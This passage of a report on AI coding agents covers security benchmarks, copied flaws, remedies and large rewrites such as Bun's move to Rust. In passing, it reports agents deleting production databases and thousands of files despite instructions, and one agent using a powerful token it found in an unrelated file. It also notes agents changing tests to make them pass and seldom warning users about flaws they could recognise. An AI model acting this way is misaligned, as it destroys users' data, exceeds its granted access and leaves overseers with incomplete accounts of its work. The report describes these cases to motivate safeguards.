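| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Security has improved a good deal since the spring, though the later agents produced only about as many working solutions as Cursor with GPT-5.5. But more than half of the best agent's working solutions still failed a security test. These agents were also reminded to follow good security practice, an advantage many vibe coders' agents don't have.

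The projects are public, so a model may remember the human repair from its training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) counts such solutions as failures, which lowers Fable 5.1's secure score from 41.3% to 37.4%. This may be slightly too strict, because the model could have found some of these repairs on its own. A few days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gave Fable 5.1's score as 36.9%, a difference of about one task.

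SusVibes has no fair human baseline. The researchers chose each feature because a programmer had got its security wrong, so the original human code would score 0% and the repaired code 100%. A fair test would give the same descriptions to programmers who had never seen the projects. Choosing features this way also makes the tasks unusually prone to security mistakes, so the scores don't mean that most code an agent writes in an ordinary project is insecure.

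### Old flaws as templates for new ones

Insecure code already in a project can make an agent's new code less secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, an agent had to fill in missing code where the project had once had a memory fault, a mistake that can make a program read or write data outside the space reserved for it. The two tasks in each pair differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

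When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell for all five models, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst affected, dropping from 91% to 42%. In a separate experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need to read. Insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure applications by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4.

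The larger effect applies only where the project contains similar code to copy. The researchers considered 804 past flaws for the C and C++ tasks, and 253 of them had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. This study also had no human comparison group, and programmers copy nearby code too.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own insecure solutions for bugs, and the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. No model warned the user about the flaw unprompted in more than 11.8% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the models cited similarly flawed code in 76.5% of cases. The experiment supports this explanation, because changing the nearby code changed the result.

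Each copied flaw adds to the debt's principal because someone has to repair it separately. Sun and colleagues warn that a copied flaw can also become a template for later changes, although they tested only a single step.

### Counting published flaws

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published security flaws that AI-written code introduced. Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, it found 78, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The project starts from public security notices, looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that earlier commit for the signature of an AI tool. Finally, it uses a language model to judge whether the commit caused the flaw, and drops cases in which a link seems unlikely.

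The 78 cases came from 46,831 notices, but that ratio is misleading because only 24% of the notices, about 11,200, had a known repair to trace. Many flaws also go unnoticed for years, so a large share of those published in this period were probably in code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Vibe Security Radar doesn't cover closed-source programs or flaws without a public repair, so it misses most cases like the Lovable sites.

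Missing signatures lower the count further. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number was five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 800 cases. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security notices. Its makers appear to have used AI heavily, but most traces of that use are gone, and the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. OpenClaw may be unusual, so an estimate based on projects like it is very uncertain.

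The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The rise could come from more AI-written code or from closer scrutiny of a few programs. Five of the ten most recent cases on the project's page in late March were in OpenClaw.

The count has no human baseline because commits without an AI tool's signature may also contain AI code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* describes direct comparisons of the security of human and AI code as still narrow. Xia and Miller compared warnings in agent and human code, not confirmed flaws.

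Studies of bugs in general are more favourable to AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), commits by three AI tools were followed by human bug fixes 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as chance would predict. However, the pull-request study identified bug fixes by keywords, a method that did poorly in Rahman and colleagues' tests. Both studies would also miss a database without access rules until someone noticed that strangers could read it.

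## Preventing failures and repaying the debt

Most remedies for the failures described so far predate AI coding tools. Benchmarks show how many of an agent's mistakes thorough tests can catch, but the case for narrow credentials, separate backups and gradual release comes from ordinary engineering and a few well-documented accidents. Some people expect better and cheaper models to repay the debt already in the code. Agents completed some very large rewrites in 2026, mostly where people supervised them closely and could compare the result with the old program. Whether a team should wait for cheaper repairs depends mainly on the risk of a serious failure in the meantime.

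### Which remedy fits which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence with coding agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier tests must pass before a merge | Regressions | Measured in benchmarks | Writing and updating tests |
| Small changes | Faults that reviewers overlook, incomplete edits | Indirect | More pull requests |
| Narrow credentials | Damage to live data | Individual cases | Setting up permissions |
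| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Individual cases | Storage and practice restores |
| Confirmation or delay before irreversible commands | Mistaken deletion | Individual cases | Interrupted or slower work |
| Gradual release with automatic rollback | Faults that appear only in production | None; carried over from ordinary engineering | Monitoring and slower releases |

*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) recommends most of these measures, but it offers a practitioner's advice without measurements. Each measure leaves gaps. Narrow credentials, for example, would not have prevented the one Amazon retail incident that involved AI. According to Hall, Amazon says an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

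### Earlier tests and small changes

In SWE-Maintain, agents' performance dropped most when their starting code already failed earlier tests, which is a good reason to keep such code out of a project. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test requirement can catch. The researchers asked agents to move 20 open-source projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing how the software behaved. They used the original programs' recorded output to create an average of more than 6,000 checks per project, which they hid from the agents.

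In 340 of 520 attempts, the agent actually replaced the old technology. The checks stopped 252 of those attempts because the new version behaved differently from the original. Six other agents then had an hour each to look for differences the checks had missed, and they found some in 60 of the remaining 88 attempts. In one case, the original program accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a timestamp, while the new version treated the same timestamp as ordinary text.

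The checks therefore raised the share of migrations with no known fault from 8% (28 of 340) to 32% (28 of 88), but about two thirds of the migrations that passed every check still had a fault. Agents would pass more often if they could run the checks while they worked, though they might then write code that passes the checks but is still faulty.

A team without good tests has to write them first. Agents can help write them, but Sawada and colleagues cite a study by Haque and others in which the tests in agents' pull requests were often insufficient and needed later additions. The team also has to stop agents from changing old tests just to make them pass. Sometimes an old test does have to change, for instance when the online shop raises its gift-card limit, so a person should approve any changes to old tests.

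Small changes give reviewers less to read, and agents seem to handle them better. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 170 real refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The programmers had changed an average of 11.5 files in each. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks. Two other models, which the paper examined more closely, edited about as many files as the programmers on jobs of up to five files. On larger jobs, they often changed the central files but missed others that depended on them.

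This evidence for small changes is indirect, because nobody gave the agents the same job in smaller pieces. The models also date from late 2025 and early 2026. Splitting a job can be awkward, too. One task required switching 244 files of NASA's F Prime flight software to a new shared file, and a team doing this in stages would have to keep the old and new arrangements working side by side.

Keeping unrelated refactoring out of a change is easier. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied agents' commits in Java projects and found that 36.6% of the refactoring operations were in commits whose descriptions didn't mention any. A reviewer of such a commit has to check the new feature and the refactoring together.

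### Credentials, backups and confirmation

Hall reports that after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company separated development and production databases by default and kept the agent away from production data during development. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, so the measure hardly needs a trial. But it is hard to apply completely. PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, even though its task didn't require one.

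Written instructions are easier to set up than permissions, but less reliable. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, describes running many Claude agents in one copy of a repository. Within about two minutes, one agent set aside uncommitted work, another brought it back, and a command then discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner told the agents never to run those commands, and the work continued. But Lemkin's agent deleted his database despite similar instructions.

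Giving each of Sumner's agents its own copy of the repository would have prevented the collisions, but the repository was so large that the copies would have filled his disk. He settled on four copies with 16 agents in each.

Backups let a team recover data that an agent deletes, though they don't help with a leak. The team needs a backup that is stored separately from the original data and that the agent's credentials can't delete. The backups on PocketOS's deleted volume didn't meet these requirements, and neither did the Git repository on the computer where Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files. With nightly backups, a team loses up to 24 hours of data, or 12 on average if a deletion is equally likely at any time. The team should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

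Asking a person to confirm each irreversible command can prevent some deletions, but only if the person recognises the danger. That would have been difficult with the Prisma command that looked like a harmless comparison. Someone who has to approve hundreds of safe commands a day may also stop reading them. Delaying deletion, as Railway does for 48 hours, still protects the data when the person approves by mistake, and it doesn't require anyone to be present when the agent runs the command.

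### Gradual release

In a gradual release, a team gives a new version to a small group of users and watches for errors before giving it to everyone. With automatic rollback, the system returns to the old version if errors exceed a set limit.

Suppose the online shop takes 10,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them through a new checkout. If the new checkout fails on one order in ten, about 10 orders fail on the first day, and the system switches back. With a full release, about 1,000 would have failed. But if the fault affects only one order in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the first day's 100 test orders will fail. The team would need a larger group or a longer trial to notice the fault.

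Some faults don't produce an error. If a missing access rule lets strangers read other people's orders, the error rate doesn't change. Others, such as the Windows defect behind Microsoft's 24-hour outage, appear only under particular conditions. If the new checkout has charged customers twice, somebody still has to refund them after the rollback.

The team has to run two versions at once, and both must work with the same database. The team can reserve the slower release for risky changes, much as Meta reserves human review for such changes in its risk-based approval.

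### How well agents refactor

A team that prevents serious failures still has to repay debt in working code. Researchers often describe agents' refactoring as mostly superficial. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) cites two studies for this. Ottenhof and others found that agents often changed annotations, which are labels attached to code, instead of the code's structure. The current figures in the other study, by Horikawa and colleagues, support the description less clearly.

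Horikawa and colleagues examined 3,907 commits in which agents set out to refactor. Edits inside a function, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of the agents' refactoring operations, compared with 24.4% of people's in an earlier study. The category that includes extracting part of a long function into a new one made up about 20% for both. The remaining operations are classed as "high-level", but these include simply renaming a function, so a large share of them doesn't mean that the changes were substantial.

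The typical commit left the number of code smells unchanged, though a few commits removed many. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' larger sample, AI commits removed about as many code smells as they added. People don't necessarily do better. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 10% of human refactorings removed code smells and more than 30% introduced new ones.

Agents and people differed more in their reasons for refactoring. Only 1.1% of the agents' commits aimed to reduce duplication, compared with 13.7% for people. The human figure comes from older research at Microsoft, and the agents may simply have done what users asked. Codex made 89% of the agent commits in the sample, all with models from 2025.

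Agents refactor code much better when somebody has already decided what to change. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings that programmers had carried out in real projects. It scored each solution by whether the tests still passed and how closely it matched the programmers' change. The best score was 69.6% with detailed instructions, but every agent scored below 8% when told only the general area that needed work.

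The lower score probably understates the agents' ability, because an agent could choose a different but equally good improvement. But the agents also tended to make minimal changes unless they had to plan first. So a team that wants to delegate repairs will probably still need someone who understands the code well enough to say what is wrong with it.

Static analysis can supply part of that diagnosis. Hagatulah and colleagues had an agent refactor 24,620 single-file programs twice, once using its own judgment and once with a tool that listed code smells and scored the file from 1 to 10. They counted an attempt as successful if the program still passed its tests and its score rose. The tool increased the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language, but the agent used three to five times as many tokens with it.

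In the files with the worst debt, those that started below 4.9 in C++ and below 7.1 in Python, the agent succeeded less often with the tool than without it, because the larger changes it attempted broke more programs. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) also found that AI refactoring broke healthy code less often, according to Hagatulah and colleagues. So a team that lets code get worse while it waits for a better model may be making that code harder for the model to fix.

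The experiment was limited to a small model that couldn't run the tests and to programs that solved contest problems. The researchers also judged the results with the same score the agent was trying to raise, which again came from Borg's employer, CodeScene. *REFINE* (2026) tested three stronger models on 450 files from real Java projects. It also reduced code smells, but its changes could still alter behaviour and needed testing and human review.

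### Large rewrites in 2026

Programmers have long considered it a serious mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub. GitHub rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent in 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the job "wasn't affordable before agents".

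Bun is the best-documented case. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory errors kept causing crashes. Rust can reject many such errors before the program runs. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate the whole program in 11 days:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide.
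2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file, and two others looked for faults in the translation. In one case, a reviewing agent found code that would have freed the same memory twice.
4. The translation took about two days, and then Claude spent roughly 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that prevented the program from compiling, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
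5. The agents then worked until the program passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The new version fixed 128 bugs, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. Claude Code has used it since June 17, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but anyone who uses Bun can check whether it works.

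The rewrite did not remove all the debt. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to bypass some of its memory checks, and kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counted more than 14,000 such places late in the work. Some are probably unavoidable because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries. Sumner deliberately kept the new code close to the old and postponed much of the clean-up until after the release.

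In SWE Refactor Bench, by contrast, agents succeeded in only 4 of 182 attempts to move a project to another language. Across all types of migration, the best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 5 of 20 projects at an average of $75 per attempt. That is about $300 per success, not including the cost of finding out which five were right. The benchmark included none of the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, so newer models may do better. But Sumner also had a test suite his agents could run, and he watched the work and corrected the process throughout.

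Other successful projects had similar advantages. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who ported part of a JavaScript engine to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The developer used hundreds of small prompts and required the new version's output to be identical to the old version's. *SDAD* (2026) reports that three developers at Google completed 39 migrations over twelve months, with a model writing about three quarters of the changes. The developers said this took roughly half the usual time. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes converting 40,000 lines of Fortran for an energy company. The old program had no tests, so Mistral first had to build a system to compare the two versions' numerical results.

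All of these accounts describe successes, mostly reported by people with a stake in the result, and failed rewrites are less likely to be made public. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. He was responding to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of a million lines per engineer per month.

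Comparing a rewrite with the old program also can't reveal the old program's faults. If the online shop's database lacks access rules, a perfect translation will lack them too. It will also keep the unexplained 500-euro limit on gift-card orders.

Cheaper agents may help most with small, repetitive repairs that nobody previously had time for. *We stopped doing migrations by hand. A bot does them now* (Alvis, 2026) describes replacing an outdated setting across the repositories of CircleCI, a company that makes testing tools. An automated process had opened 150 pull requests by the next day, and it still runs on a schedule. Alvis reviewed the changes, and each team decided when to merge them. Spotify has a similar agent, and Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026), in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, list the resulting pull-request bottlenecks among the problems they had to handle.

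### Whether to repair now or wait

Suppose a tangled part of the online shop's payment code would take 100 hours to repair now, but only 50 next year with a better model. Until then, the code causes 30 hours of extra work. It may also have a 2% chance of causing a serious failure during the year, which would take up 2,000 hours. The expected loss from that risk is 2% of 2,000 hours, or 40 hours.

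| Hours | Repair now | Wait, no failure risk | Wait, 2% failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra work meanwhile | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost of failure | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 120 |

Counting the failure risk turns the 20 hours saved by waiting into an average loss of 20 hours. The two choices would take the same number of hours on average if the risk were 1%, because 1% of 2,000 hours equals the 20 hours saved.

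A team can rarely tell whether a piece of code has a 1% or a 2% chance of failing in a year. Even a year without failures across 100 equally risky pieces would be weak evidence, since the chance of such a year is 37% if the risk is 1% and 13% if it is 2%. The team can still judge the risk roughly from what the code does. It can probably leave a clumsy report page alone, but a missing access rule on a customer database needs immediate repair.

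The repair can also cause a failure. Say the chance is 1% now and 0.5% with next year's model, and a failure would lose 2,000 hours. The expected loss is then 20 hours if developers make the repair now and 10 if they wait a year.

The repair may also take longer than the estimated 50 hours next year. If 40 of the 100 hours go to deciding what to change and checking the result, and a better model halves only the other 60, the repair will take 70 hours. With the 30 hours of extra work, the total is 100, so waiting saves nothing even if there is no risk of failure. The repair would also take 70 hours if the work took half as long per line but grew by 40% because new code had come to depend on the old.

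The prospect of a faster repair doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. If a repair would take 100 hours now, 50 in a year and 25 in two years, waiting the second year saves only 25 hours of repair but causes another 30 hours of work.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will do the repair next year. If nobody does and the shop keeps the code for five years, the code causes 150 hours of extra work, even without a failure. Repairing now is therefore better if the chance of such neglect is above about 29%, since 0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 150 is roughly 100.

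Neglect is common. In Liu and colleagues' study, teams didn't seem to be working through old warnings. Hagatulah and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of developers used a tool to track technical debt and 7% of organisations monitored it systematically. A scheduled process like Alvis's can get simple repairs done without anyone having to find the time. Making a named person responsible for fixing the tangled payment code by a set date would help, but the code can still fail before then, as Berkeley's CalMail did while the university waited for its replacement.
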